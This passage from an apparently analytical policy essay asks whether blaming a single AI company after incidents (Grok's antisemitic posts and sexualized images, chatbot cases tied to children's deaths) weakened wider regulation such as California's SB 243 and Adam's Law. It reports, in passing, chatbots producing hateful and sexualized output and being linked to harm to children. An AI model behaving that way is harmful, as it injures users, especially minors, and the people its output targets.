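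Political ties are harder to assess. Musk was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, but the two men fell out publicly in June 2025, a month before the posts. Florida and seven of the eight states that later sued OpenAI had Republican attorneys general, while both states that sued over Grok's images had Democratic ones. With so few cases, this partisan pattern could be a coincidence. Access to politicians may also matter. Altman tried to reach Newsom before the vote on Adam's Law, but Gizmodo could not establish whether he influenced the text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

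### Whether a narrow law can replace a broad one

A sceptic could argue that the general rules that followed were too weak to count as reform. A weak law can make a stronger one less likely, because legislators can say they have already dealt with the problem. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster doesn't prove that legislators learned from it, since many such laws mostly reinforce existing policy.

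SB 243 is some evidence that blaming one firm can prevent wider reform. Newsom signed it and vetoed AB 1064, the outcome Common Sense Media had feared. OpenAI then used SB 243's language in its own ballot measure. Senator Steve Padilla's office says he accused the company of trying to "freeze" further regulation. NPR reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington also drew heavily on SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

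In California the effect didn't last. Padilla called SB 243 a first step, put stronger language into another bill, SB 300, and saw Adam's Law enacted eleven months after SB 243. Other states may keep their weaker versions longer, particularly if they have no legislator as persistent as Padilla and no bereaved family living there.

Still, the need to satisfy Newsom and the trade groups seems to explain the cuts to SB 243 better than blame on a single firm does.

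Blame may have had more influence on how legislators defined the products they regulated. DeLeo and colleagues note that the way people frame an event narrows the solutions they consider. The first chatbot lawsuit over a child's death was against Character.AI, which sold relationships with characters. Legislators then wrote laws about "companion" chatbots, and companies can now dispute whether a general assistant is one. If the first widely reported death had involved a homework assistant, the laws might have covered all chatbots more clearly.

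This is probably the best version of the sceptic's argument, but it doesn't fit every case. California's definition almost certainly includes ChatGPT, and the EU ban seems to leave out the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious.

### What four incidents cannot show

Four incidents are too few to tell the explanations apart. Grok's posts had few identifiable victims, no bill was pending, and regulating the posts faced serious legal obstacles, so any of these could explain why no rule followed. The incidents also influenced one another. Two involved the same company, and legislators cited both deaths when they passed SB 243.

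All four cases are famous, which is another problem. If blaming one company usually makes a harm disappear from politics, the best examples would be harms that few people remember. A proper test would start from a complete list of incidents and compare how often a general rule followed when people blamed one company with how often one followed when they blamed the whole industry.

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, compared 14 crises, mostly disasters and attacks. Seven led to policy reform, six to little more than fine tuning, and one, the collapse of a hall in Israel, to no change. They warned that they could not generalize from these results because the cases were not selected to be representative.

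It is also early to judge whether blaming one firm prevents wider reform. DeLeo and colleagues note that policy changes often take a decade or more to appear, and in December 2026 Grok's antisemitic posts were only 17 months old. A rule on such output could still follow, perhaps after another company's chatbot produces something similar.
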